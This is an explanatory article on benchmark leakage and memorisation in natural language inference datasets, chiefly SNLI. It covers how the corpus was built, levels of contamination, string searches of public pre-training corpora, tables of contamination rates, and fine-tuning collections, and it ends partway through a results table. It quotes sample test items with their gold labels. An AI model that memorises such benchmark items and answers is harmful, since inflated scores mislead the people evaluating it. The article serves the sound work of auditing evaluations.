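# Benchmark leakage and memorisation in language-model scores on SNLI and other natural language inference datasets

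## What SNLI tests and how a model could know the answers

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of judging how one sentence bears on the truth of another. Each item pairs a premise, assumed to be true, with a hypothesis. The right answer is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. Researchers have long used the task to test whether a program understands language. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, was the first good NLI dataset large enough to train a neural network on.

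SNLI's items and labels have been on the public web since the dataset's release. Large language models are trained on text collected from the web, so a model may have been trained on the test items and their answers before being evaluated on them. Leakage and contamination are the usual names for the presence of benchmark items in training data. Leakage is harmful when it raises a model's score above what the model would have reached without it, and the size of that increase is the score's inflation.

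### How Stanford built the corpus

The instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave to their crowdworkers contain a complete example. The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field", and it comes with one hypothesis for each label:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
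- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The contradiction holds only under the convention that both sentences describe the same photo. Otherwise, some dogs could run while other pets sat. Bowman and colleagues adopted this convention because the lack of one had caused problems in earlier datasets. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but are neutral if they describe two different boats.

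Almost all the premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photos. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, with 550,152 in the training split and 10,000 each in the development and test splits. About 4,000 of the training pairs take their premises from another image collection, VisualGenome. No caption appears in more than one split.

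Every test pair then went to four more workers, who each chose a label without knowing which one the writer had intended. Including the writer's label, each pair had five votes, and any label with at least three became the "gold" label, which counts as correct. All five votes agreed on 58% of the checked pairs. About 2% had no label with three votes and are marked with a dash instead of a gold label.

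The usable test set is therefore smaller than the round number. *Natural Language Inference and the Dataset*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has code that reads the test file and drops the unlabelled pairs, leaving 9,824 items: 3,368 entailment, 3,237 contradiction and 3,219 neutral. The development set has 9,842 after the same cleaning, and the two figures are easy to confuse. One percentage point on the test set is about 98 items. The answers are also exposed, since the code downloads a zip file from Stanford's website and reads the gold labels directly from it.

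### The other datasets

Five more NLI datasets come up repeatedly in work on leakage.

- **MNLI** (also MultiNLI) applies SNLI's method to ten genres of written and spoken English, from travel guides to telephone calls. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 pairs and kept the test labels private.
- **RTE** merges several annual entailment challenges. The version in general use comes from *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language-understanding tests, which folds neutral and contradiction into a single label, "not entailment".
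- **SICK** has about 10,000 pairs, which Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *The SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) dataset for relatedness and entailment*, generated by rewriting photo captions and video descriptions. The captions come from Flickr8K, the collection that Flickr30k later extended, so SICK and SNLI share some of their ancestry.
- **ANLI** is adversarial. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid workers to write hypotheses that a strong model of the day would get wrong, over three rounds with progressively stronger models, and ended with 3,200 test items.
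- **XNLI** exists because MNLI's test set was private. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, collected 7,500 new English items by MNLI's procedure, hired translators to put them into 14 other languages, and copied the labels across from the English.

Keeping the MNLI and RTE test labels private gives limited protection, because researchers who want a quick score use the validation split, whose labels are public. *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper on very small models, does so for all of GLUE. A language model's published MNLI score is therefore often based on items whose answers anyone can download.

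### How a language model gets a score

Older NLI systems were classifiers with three outputs. A language model produces text, so the evaluator has to turn each item into a prompt and the model's response back into a label. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, used a common recipe on six Llama and Mistral models. Their prompt gives the premise and the hypothesis, lists "A. Entailment", "B. Neutral" and "C. Contradiction", and stops after the word "Answer:". For each letter *c* they computed the negative log-likelihood,

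NLL(*c*) = −log *p*(*c* | prompt),

and took the letter with the lowest value, which is simply the letter the model finds most probable. Other evaluators compare the probabilities of label words, such as "entailment" or "yes", or let a chat model write freely and search its reply for a label. The choice has some bearing on leakage. A copy of the SNLI file ties a pair of sentences to the word "entailment", never to the letter A, so a model that had stored the row would still need to get from the word to the letter.

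A zero-shot prompt contains only the test item, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before it. Madaan and colleagues found that accuracy on SNLI, MNLI, HANS (a set of template-generated trick items) and ANLI was poor with no examples, improved markedly with one, and rose little beyond about ten. A poor zero-shot score may therefore reflect only the model's unfamiliarity with the format.

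Random guessing among three labels gets 33.3%. Always answering "entailment" on the SNLI test set gets 34.3%, and the equivalent strategy on MNLI gets 36.5% or 35.6%, depending on which half of the test set is used. RTE has two labels, so random guessing gets 50%. In SICK, by contrast, 5,595 of the 9,840 pairs are neutral, so always answering "neutral" gets 57%.

A perfect score on SNLI is not a sensible target. A single annotator's label matches the gold label 89.0% of the time, and even that overstates agreement, because the annotator's own vote helped decide the gold label. The best system in the published results listed on Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* page reached 93.1% in 2021, after training for the task. A system that agrees with the majority more often than individual annotators do has learned something about this corpus and its writers,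 some of which may not be inference.

### Levels of exposure

"The model has seen SNLI" can mean several things, which differ greatly in how they could affect a score. Suppose a test item paired the sentence about the dogs with "There are animals outdoors". The training data might then contain any of the following.

| Level | What the training data contain |
|---|---|
| Source-text overlap | "Two dogs are running through a field", in a list of photo captions |
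| Input-only leakage | The caption and "There are animals outdoors", side by side, without a label |
| Input-and-label leakage | Both sentences and the word "entailment" |
| Near-duplicate | "A pair of dogs race across a meadow", "Animals are outside", "entailment" |
| Training-split exposure | Thousands of labelled SNLI training pairs, some of them about dogs in fields, but not this one |

Source-text overlap is harmless or nearly so because of how Stanford built SNLI. Each caption served as the premise for an entailment, a neutral and a contradiction, so a model that has memorised the caption has learned nothing about which label goes with which hypothesis. Such overlap is also very common. When Madaan and colleagues searched a training corpus for runs of eight tokens shared with test items, loose settings flagged large parts of SNLI and MNLI, with no effect on accuracy. They attributed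 the matches to premises that were already public text.

Scholars disagree about whether input-only leakage, in which a model trains on unlabelled test inputs, is contamination. In their survey *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024) count it as contamination, one step below full exposure of items with their labels. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) do not, because they require contamination to carry a signal about the correct label. They call training on unlabelled test inputs "transductive learning", a recognised technique, though they grant that it probably raises scores by making the model familiar with the test's style. The second view seems more accurate for NLI items, because the label is the whole answer. Still, the disagreement is a good reason to state which kind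 of leakage a study found. The distinction between input-only and input-and-label matches goes back to Dodge and colleagues, and recent audits such as *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) still use it.

Input-and-label leakage is the most serious kind, because a model can memorise the answer itself. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, lists three ways benchmark items enter a large corpus: web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the evaluation splits. SNLI could enter by the last route through several files. Besides the original download, Stanford's page links to the harder part of the test set, a spell-checked version of the development and test sets, and e-SNLI, which adds written explanations to the items. Xu and colleagues note that the most damaging kind of exposure is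 also the easiest to find.

Near-duplicates are harder to find. The search behind *K2-Horizon* looks for shared runs of eight words or tokens and, according to the report, will miss a paraphrased or translated item. It may also miss a spell-checked copy if the correction leaves no shared run of eight. SNLI also contains near-duplicates of its own, because it has about five captions per photo and many of the photos are similar. The training data on Hugging Face include a white dog on "a rocky shoreline", a "fuzzy white lap dog" on "a rocky beach" and a small white dog on "a pebble covered beach", each with hypotheses about dogs on beaches. Researchers have to choose how similar two items must be to count as duplicates. *DCR* (2025), a paper on measuring contamination, sets a threshold on similarity of meaning. In its example, a benchmark sentence calling Donald Trump the 47th president is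 "leaked" by a training sentence saying that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. The term is not useful when applied this loosely, because nearly every caption about dogs would then leak the dogs item.

SNLI's training split is meant for training models. Palavalli and colleagues call the result of such training "prior task understanding" and do not count it as contamination, though they note that it may falsify a claim of zero-shot performance. If one model has trained on half a million SNLI pairs and another has never seen the format, their scores are little evidence of which infers better. When Palavalli and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a small, older language model, extra training on either the test items or similar items from outside the test set, the two often helped about equally. They tested summarisation and question answering, so the result only suggests that the same could happen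 in NLI.

### Four ways to a correct answer

The gold label for the dogs item is "entailment". A model could infer this label from the facts that dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. It could also recall the label if it had stored the two sentences with it.

A model could also rely on a dataset cue, a surface feature that occurs more often with one label than with the others. "There are animals outdoors" contains several such cues. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, checked 100 test pairs by hand and found three hypotheses of the form "There is X" or "There are X", all entailments. Bowman and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on only 100 pairs, and it learned to link "playing" in the premise with "outside" in the hypothesis, because most of the photographed scenes are outdoors. Classifiers that never see the premise do far better than chance on SNLI.

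Finally, the model could rely on prior belief. There are animals outdoors whatever any photo shows, and a model prone to attestation bias answers "entailment" to a hypothesis it already treats as true. Hugging Face's *Stanford Natural Language Inference* dataset card warns that what is true given the premise can differ from what is true in the world. However, Bowman judged that 47 of the 100 pairs required commonsense knowledge, for instance that one makes a snow angel by playing in snow. Using such knowledge is part of the task, but it should not replace the premise.

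All four routes end at "entailment", and the scorer records one correct answer. On the couch hypothesis they start to separate, since pets do sit on couches and a model going by plausibility would be tempted to answer wrongly. But accuracy adds up all the items and discards that information. A little algebra shows how much it hides. Let *a* be the accuracy a model would have without any recall, and suppose it has memorised the labels of a random fraction *m* of the test set. Its score is then

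*A* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*.

A score of 88% is equally consistent with a model with *a* = 0.88 that has memorised none of the test and one with *a* = 0.85 that has memorised a fifth of it. In the second case, memorisation inflates the score by *m*(1 − *a*), or three points, because the model would have got most of the memorised items right anyway. *a* itself combines inference, cues and belief in unknown proportions.

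Telling the routes apart requires a comparison in which they would produce different scores. Madaan and colleagues ran one, though their aim was to study human disagreement. They used ChaosNLI, which has 100 new human judgements for each of about 1,500 SNLI items. On a quarter of those items, the new majority differs from the released gold label. A model that reproduced the released labels from memory would score 100% against them and about 75% against the new majority. None of the six models showed this pattern. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, matched the released labels on 64.6% of the items and the new majority on 67.3%, and the two figures were within three points of each other for every model. This is evidence against wholesale memorisation in these six models, but the comparison would not detect a model that had memorised a few per cent of the items. The ChaosNLI items are also harder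 than SNLI as a whole.

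## Searching pre-training data for test items

A direct way to check for leakage is to search a model's pre-training corpus for the test items. This corpus is the enormous collection of text on which the model learns to predict the next word during pre-training, the first and longest phase of its training. Most developers keep their corpora private, but several large ones are public, and researchers have searched them for SNLI and related datasets.

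Published figures for the share of SNLI's test set in a public corpus range from 0.04% to over 90%, and researchers obtained both extremes with the same search tool. Most of that spread probably depends on whether the corpus included a copy of the dataset.

### How test items get in

Much of the text in these corpora comes from Common Crawl, a web archive that releases a new snapshot about once a month. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, described two ways a benchmark can end up in a snapshot. Its creators may have taken text from web pages that are also in the snapshot, or somebody may have uploaded the finished benchmark to the web. In the first case only the source text overlaps, as with the Wikipedia passages behind much of ANLI, while an upload can also include the hypotheses and labels.

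Code repositories seem to matter most for SNLI. Developers include source code in a corpus so that models learn to program, and many GitHub projects store test data alongside their code. Soldaini and colleagues (2024) traced many of the benchmark copies in Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, to its GitHub portion, even though they had already removed data-heavy files such as JSON and CSV. The corpus for OLMo 2, a later model from the same institute, takes code only from repositories with at least two stars (users' bookmarks) and excludes files in which a single word makes up over 30% of the text, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting training data. A plain file of sentence pairs from a project with a few stars would pass both filters.

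Mirrors and derived datasets create more copies of test items. A crawler can save a hosting site's page that displays a dataset's rows. e-SNLI contains the same items as SNLI, so deleting SNLI by name from a corpus would leave e-SNLI's copies in place. SICK also circulates as a task from SemEval-2014, a competition for language-processing systems. Research papers quote examples too, usually with the label and sometimes with a discussion of why it is right, and Dolma includes about 40 million open-access papers. Papers quote few of a dataset's items, but they may repeat popular examples many times.

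Cleaning can also separate an item from its answer. C4, a corpus made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, keeps only lines that have at least three words and end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. If a page shows a premise, a hypothesis and the label "entailment" on three separate lines, this filter keeps the two sentences if they end in full stops but removes the label. If the page puts all three in one row with the label at the end, the filter removes the whole row. Because cleaning rules differ, the same page can produce input-only leakage in one corpus, full leakage in another and none in a third.

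### From a test item to a count

A search begins with normalisation, which removes differences that do not matter. Dodge and colleagues ignored capital letters and punctuation. The recipe in *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on a corpus of mostly permissively licensed text, goes further. It unifies variant Unicode characters, converts everything to lower case, splits the text into words and deletes common English words. "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes something like "two dogs running field". This catches more altered copies but also makes different sentences look alike. Many lists of common words include "not", so deleting the listed words can turn a hypothesis and its negation into the same string.

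The searcher then chooses whether to look for the premise, the hypothesis, both, or both with the label. A match on the hypothesis is usually more informative than a match on the premise, because a crowdworker wrote the hypothesis for the dataset and it was not on the web before. However, many hypotheses are so short that other people have written the same sentence independently.

The next choice is between matching a whole field and matching an n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024). The choice may matter little for long exam questions, but it can decide the result for SNLI. The dogs premise has seven words and its hypothesis, "There are animals outdoors", has four. Even with the label "entailment"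 added, the complete item is 12 words long, so a search for 13-word runs cannot find it. An 8-word search could find it only if the copy has the two sentences in the same order with nothing in between, because the match must include words from both. Fifty characters is also longer than either sentence. A report that a 13-gram filter removed all benchmark items from a corpus is therefore weak evidence that short SNLI items were removed.

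To reduce false alarms, *MixtureVitae* filters out boilerplate such as exam instructions and drops every 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's training split. The remaining 13-grams are specific to the test split, which helps distinguish test leakage from exposure to the training split.

An n-gram search also needs a threshold, because an item can match in part. Madaan and colleagues scored each item by the percentage of its tokens that lay inside an 8-gram found in the training data. At a threshold of zero, a single matching 8-gram flags an item, and almost every ANLI item had one. HANS, whose sentences come from templates, had almost no flagged items at any threshold. *DataComp-LM* (2024) uses a stricter convention from the Llama 2 paper, under which an item is "dirty" if more than 80% of its tokens match. It also reports results on a "clean" subset of items with less than 20% of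 tokens matching.

For NLI, these percentages depend on how long the premise is. If only the dogs premise matched, which is seven of the item's eleven words, the SNLI item would score 64% and would not count as dirty under the 80% rule. An ANLI-style item with a 60-word Wikipedia passage and a 10-word hypothesis would score 86% if only the passage matched, and would count as dirty even though the corpus lacked its hypothesis too.

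Someone has to open the matching documents, because a hit may be a list of photo captions, a research paper or a copy of the test file, and only the last two are likely to have the label nearby. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a 13-gram search for 12 benchmarks in four open corpora. Three question-answering and exam benchmarks stood out, with the most matches in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Inspection showed that the matches were overlapping encyclopaedic passages and that the answers had not leaked.

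### Counting sentences separately

Dodge and colleagues searched C4's 365 million documents for the test inputs of GLUE, which includes MNLI and RTE. They counted each field separately and required the whole sentence to match exactly, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. C4 contained 15.2% of MNLI's premises and 14.2% of its hypotheses. It also contained 6.0% of RTE's first sentences and 10.8% of its second sentences.

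These high percentages cannot show that a premise and its hypothesis ever appeared together, since the matches could come from unrelated news articles and forum posts. In QNLI, another GLUE task, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. Text that was on the web before the benchmark existed turns up far more often than questions written for the benchmark.

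MNLI's hypotheses do not fit that pattern, since crowdworkers wrote them too. The most likely explanation is that many are short, ordinary sentences. Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for inputs together with their labels, and found no case where both had come from a dataset hosted on the web. C4's punctuation rule may be part of the reason.

### Counting whole pairs

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) used a stricter criterion, counting an item as contaminated only if all its input fields, such as both sentences of an NLI pair, appeared word for word in the same document. They built a search tool for this and other analyses and ran it on 82 test sets and four corpora. They chose tasks with at least two inputs because a single sentence may occur naturally, while two sentences from the same item are more likely to come from the dataset.

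They ignored labels, which are sometimes unavailable and come in several forms. An RTE item may be labelled "entailment" in one copy and "0" in another. They also did not require the sentences to be next to each other, since copies differ in order and separators. The table gives the percentage of test items they found. "Matched" MNLI is the half of the test set whose genres also appear in the training split.

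| Test set | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| MNLI (matched) | 1.65 | 1.77 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| SICK | 0.31 | 0.18 | 4.79 | 52.61 |
| RTE | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 67.47 |

In C4, requiring both sentences of a pair to appear together cuts the match rate for MNLI from about 15% to under 2%, and for RTE from between 6% and 11% to 0.2%. Most of the sentences Dodge and colleagues found evidently did not appear there as pairs.

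SNLI's figures amount to about four of its 10,000 test items in C4 and 122 in RedPajama. Memorising all 122 could raise a model's score by at most 1.2 points. C4 and OSCAR consist of web pages, while The Pile and RedPajama also include code and research papers, which is consistent with SNLI's higher rates in those two. e-SNLI uses the same sentences as SNLI, so the rates for the two datasets should be almost the same if the tool is working, and they are.

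RTE and SICK behave quite differently. The share of RTE test items found is 0.13% in The Pile and 67.47% in RedPajama, with hardly any corpora in between. One would expect this if test sets leak as whole files, since a corpus either includes a repository containing the test set or does not. RedPajama's figure of about two-thirds might mean that it contains the files of some of RTE's annual challenges and not others, though Elazar and colleagues do not say so. MNLI stays near 2% in every corpus, which looks more like short sentences turning up together by chance than like copies of the dataset. Chance matches are more likely in long documents, and the longest in The Pile, an encyclopaedia, runs to 28 million tokens.

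Elazar and colleagues call their percentages an upper bound on exact-match contamination. The true number of exact copies could be lower, because the count may include pairs that occur together by chance. Total leakage could be higher, because the search misses any item with even one changed word. They write in their summary that 67 of the 82 datasets do not appear in the corpora, but going by their table, this means in practice that no corpus contained 5% or more of the test set. SNLI and MNLI are both in this group.

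### The same search on Dolma

All four corpora are now old. C4 dates from 2019, The Pile from 2020, and the OSCAR and RedPajama releases from 2023. SNLI is not rare in at least one later corpus, so these four are not a reliable guide to how often it occurs in pre-training data generally.

Soldaini and colleagues searched Dolma with a tool built by Elazar and colleagues and found over 90% of the test sets of both SNLI and e-SNLI, and all of SICK. They list six datasets as completely contaminated, but SICK and the SemEval-2014 task are the same data, as are the diagnostic sets of NLI items from GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE. They excluded the contaminated datasets from their own evaluations.

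RedPajama also includes GitHub code, so code alone does not explain a jump from 1.22% to over 90%. But the two corpora took their code from different collections. Dolma's comes from The Stack, a large archive of permissively licensed repositories, while RedPajama imitates the data for Meta's first LLaMA model, whose code came from a Google collection. One repository containing all of SNLI would be enough to explain the difference.

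As with the other four corpora, the search did not look for labels. But a test file in a GitHub repository would normally include them, because the code alongside it uses them to compute a score. It is sensible to assume that a model trained on this version of Dolma was exposed to SNLI's test items, probably with their answers, though it may not have memorised them.

### Newer counts from OLMo's data

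Dolma's figure does not apply to the institute's later models, because the OLMo 2 corpus reuses only Dolma's papers, mathematics and encyclopaedia text. Its web pages come from another collection, and its code comes from StarCoder, a filtered set of GitHub repositories.

The most recent NLI counts for this corpus are from November 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) made them for *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, a study of why models still do well on NLI items after some of the words are removed. They used the development sets of MNLI and RTE and the test sets of ANLI. They searched the corpus for two evenly spaced 13-grams from each premise and hypothesis, and for the full text if it had no more than 50 words. They counted a premise or hypothesis as found if either 13-gram occurred in the corpus, or if the full text did and was at least 13 words long. They set this minimum because a sentence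 like "The man is asleep." occurs in any large corpus.

| Dataset | Premises found | Hypotheses of 13 or more words found |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 21% | 18 of 448 (4%) |
| RTE | 24% | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| ANLI, round 1 | 72% | 10 of 273 (4%) |
| ANLI, round 2 | 71% | 5 of 218 (2%) |
| ANLI, round 3 | 34% | 3 of 228 (1%) |

The rate of about 70% for ANLI premises does not by itself show that the dataset leaked. The premises in its first two rounds are passages from Wikipedia, which the OLMo 2 corpus includes, so one would expect a rate like this even if nobody had ever uploaded ANLI. As with SNLI's captions, a memorised MNLI premise does not reveal the label, because it comes with a hypothesis for each label.

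The hypothesis column is better evidence. If the corpus had contained a complete plain-text copy of MNLI's development set, nearly all of the 448 long hypotheses should have matched. Only 18 did, which comes close to ruling out such a copy. The 18 could be quotations in papers, or hypotheses that repeat a long stretch of a premise taken from a public source. RTE's rate is higher, at 12%, but that is only three matching sentences.

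The count is much less informative about single items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis sampled 2,000 MNLI items, but only 448 had hypotheses long enough to test. The study did not include SNLI, and the same method would have trouble with it because a hypothesis like "There are animals outdoors" is far shorter than 13 words. The models they tested include OLMo 3, whose corpus was not yet searchable, so the counts are a lower bound for these models.

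Few published counts of SNLI test items cover newer corpora, but tools exist to produce them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index that can be as small as 26% of the size of the text it covers, which makes exact search practical at web scale. The index covers The Pile, the web corpus DCLM and two Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, and its developers plan to add new snapshots and publish contamination rates for them. A search for SNLI in this index would need to match both full sentences of each pair, as Elazar and colleagues did, because searching for long n-grams would miss most of the test set.

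### What a string search misses

An exact search can miss a copy that differs only in formatting. SNLI's download contains each sentence several times, once as plain text and again with brackets around the grammatical phrases. If a corpus has only the bracketed version, a search for the plain sentence will fail unless it strips punctuation first. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis warn that their counts would miss such reformatted copies, particularly in code repositories.

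String search cannot find test items that have been translated. A model could, for instance, be trained on an XNLI item in French and tested on it in English. Machine-translated training data add to the problem. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus of English web documents translated into 36 languages. Its developers looked for benchmark items in the English originals, where an n-gram search still works, and flagged 34,969 documents, or 0.0002%.

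Paraphrases are the hardest test items to find because there is no fixed string to search for. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for what they call semantic duplicates, texts that express a test item's content in different words. They used an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. For each test item, they took passages from the closest 0.1% of the data and asked a language model whether each was a duplicate. They then checked 190 of these judgements by hand and used a stronger model to recheck the positives.

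Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo's pre-training data and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. The Olmo team had filtered the data in the usual way, but these duplicates remained. When the search counted only the single closest passage for each CodeForces problem, the share was 28.4%. The full corpus presumably contains more duplicates than the 1% sample.

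Spiesberger and colleagues tested coding and reasoning benchmarks, and it is not obvious how their result transfers to NLI. SNLI does resemble MBPP in having items so generic that people can duplicate them without knowing the benchmark. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which thousands of programmers have done independently. The study also found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. SNLI's captions describe common scenes, such as dogs in fields and men playing guitars, so the web must contain a great many paraphrases of them.

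An NLI item is a relation between two sentences, so a duplicate would have to preserve that relation. "The dogs are running" and "The dogs are sleeping" are close neighbours in most embeddings, so a similarity search would return both, even though they have opposite labels for a premise about running dogs. Another version of the paper, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), reports that the search kept only passages of 50 to 2,048 tokens. A lone SNLI pair is shorter than that and would have been excluded before the comparison began. Anyone repeating the study for SNLI would need to include shorter passages and use a judge that checks the label as well as the topic.

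### Looking in the CONDA database first

The Data Contamination Database, which grew out of the 2024 CONDA workshop, is a public collection of contamination findings, so it makes sense to check it before running a new search. Contributors name the corpus or model, the benchmark and the percentage found in each split, and give evidence that others can discuss before the entry is added. When Sainz and colleagues summarised the database in June 2024, it had 566 entries from 23 contributors. SNLI, e-SNLI, XNLI, SICK and GLUE all had entries for C4, OSCAR, The Pile and RedPajama.

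The database is more useful for finding evidence of contamination than for judging that evidence. It counts any share above 0% as a contamination event, so about four test items were enough to put SNLI on the list for C4. Sainz and colleagues warn that the entries are "hardly comparable" because the methods behind them differ so much. Some entries rest on string searches and others on a model's answers to prompts. Several entries for one benchmark may not be independent confirmations either, since the NLI entries for these four corpora closely follow the tests by Elazar and colleagues.

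At least one label in the June 2024 summary seems to be wrong. The summary lists the RedPajama results under the corpus's second version, but Elazar and colleagues describe the April 2023 release, which was the first. The second version consists only of Common Crawl pages, without the GitHub code or the papers, so the label could lead someone checking a model trained on that version to conclude wrongly that two-thirds of RTE's test set was in the data.

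A missing entry doesn't show that a corpus is free of test items either. The summary's table of contaminated corpora omits Dolma, and it lists only two programming benchmarks for The Stack, the source of Dolma's code. A reader relying on this table would have found SNLI under four corpora that contain at most 1.22% of its test set, and would have missed the one that contains over 90%.

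## Checking fine-tuning data and copied benchmarks

Searching a pre-training corpus covers only the first phase of a model's training. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In instruction tuning, a common kind of fine-tuning, each example is a task written as an instruction, followed by the right answer. Several early instruction-tuning collections consisted of existing research datasets in a new format. A model could therefore learn from SNLI's labelled training split even if its pre-training corpus contained none of SNLI.

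Fine-tuning data can also be easier to detect than pre-training data. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) tested statistical methods for telling whether a model had trained on a given text. The methods did about as well as guessing on pre-training data, but on fine-tuning data they ranged from near guessing to separating seen from unseen texts almost perfectly.

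### SNLI in instruction-tuning collections

The fine-tuning data for FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model from Google, included SNLI. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) report in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that they fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on 62 public datasets. They wrote ten templates for each dataset to turn its items into instructions, and added a list of the possible answers for classification tasks. They used at most 30,000 training examples per dataset, so FLAN was trained on no more than about 5% of SNLI's training split.

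FLAN's developers wanted to report zero-shot scores, so they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and tuned the model without any datasets from the cluster they were about to test. For the NLI tests, they also left out paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same is so close to judging entailment. Google's *Introducing FLAN* (2021) explains that they excluded whole clusters because training on one question-answering dataset might help a model with another, even if the two share no items.

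The name FLAN covers several models fine-tuned on different data. The model used for the published NLI scores was fine-tuned without NLI datasets, but the one used for the reading-comprehension scores had SNLI in its fine-tuning mixture. Any model fine-tuned on the full FLAN collection, with nothing held out, has been trained on SNLI. A developer may also list "FLAN" as part of a larger mixture, so SNLI can be in the training data without being named.

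*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the paper on the T0 model, uses a similar design, training on some tasks and testing on others. This protects only the held-out tasks, and only for the models in that paper. For any other model, an evaluator has to find the list of fine-tuning datasets and check it for SNLI, e-SNLI, GLUE (which includes MNLI and RTE) and any collection that might contain them.

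The contamination database from the CONDA workshop has 14 entries for FLAN, including ANLI and SuperGLUE but not SNLI. These more likely concern test items in the pre-training data than in the instruction data. In their summary of the database, Sainz and colleagues cite the FLAN paper as an example of searching pre-training data for shared 13-word runs. In that paper, Wei and colleagues found no evidence that such overlap had substantially affected their results. A separate entry does concern instruction data. It reports that xP3, a set of prompts built from research datasets, used validation data from the translation benchmark FLORES for training.

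### Which split the model trained on

Using SNLI's training split is legitimate, but in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) regard an experiment as completely invalid if the model trained on the labelled test split. If the model trained on the training or development split, its score remains comparable with those of other models that used the same splits, but claims of zero-shot or few-shot performance are false. They give GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained GPT-4 on part of the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, so GPT-4's GSM8K score is not zero-shot.

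Many published MNLI scores come from the development split. The conventions for training data allow developers to add that split to a fine-tuning mixture, but a developer who does so has trained on data that others use as the test set.

Models can be exposed to benchmark data after pre-training in ways that no list of datasets records. Many developers fine-tune on text that another model produced, and Sainz and colleagues warn that a contaminated "teacher" model can pass on benchmark material this way. They also point out that companies have used customers' inputs to improve deployed models, and that researchers have sent standard benchmarks to those models for years. An evaluator's prompt normally contains the test item without its answer, so for SNLI this second route would mostly leak sentence pairs without their labels.

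### Comparing older and newer datasets

If a model's developers do not publish their fine-tuning data, an indirect check is to compare the model's scores on datasets released before and after they collected that data. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) is the best-known study of this kind. Li and Flanigan use the term to mean that a model's training data includes examples of the task, from any split. Even if none of those examples are test items, the model's score is no longer zero-shot.

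Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to LLaMA and its descendants, on 16 classification datasets. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 combinations and newer in the other 56. Models beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label, significantly more often on the older datasets. Li and Flanigan then excluded the combinations in which a model could write examples of the task on request. Only one of the 51 remaining combinations with newer datasets showed a statistically significant improvement over the baseline.

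Their NLI results come from four older datasets and a newer one, NLI4Wills, about the validity of statements in legal wills. They did not test SNLI or MNLI. WNLI consists of pronoun puzzles rewritten as entailment items, and CB is a small dataset about what speakers commit themselves to. The table gives zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, for the five OpenAI models.

| Dataset (year) | Test items | Majority baseline | davinci | davinci-001 | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
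|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (2009) | 277 | 52.7 | 29.6 | 57.4 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 72.6 |
| WNLI (2011) | 71 | 56.3 | 33.8 | 43.7 | 66.2 | 60.6 | 66.2 |
| QNLI (2018) | 5,463 | 50.5 | 28.0 | 49.5 | 57.2 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| CB (2019) | 56 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 75.0 |
| NLI4Wills (2022) | 255 | 55.7 | 17.6 | 23.1 | 15.7 | 33.7 | 41.6 |

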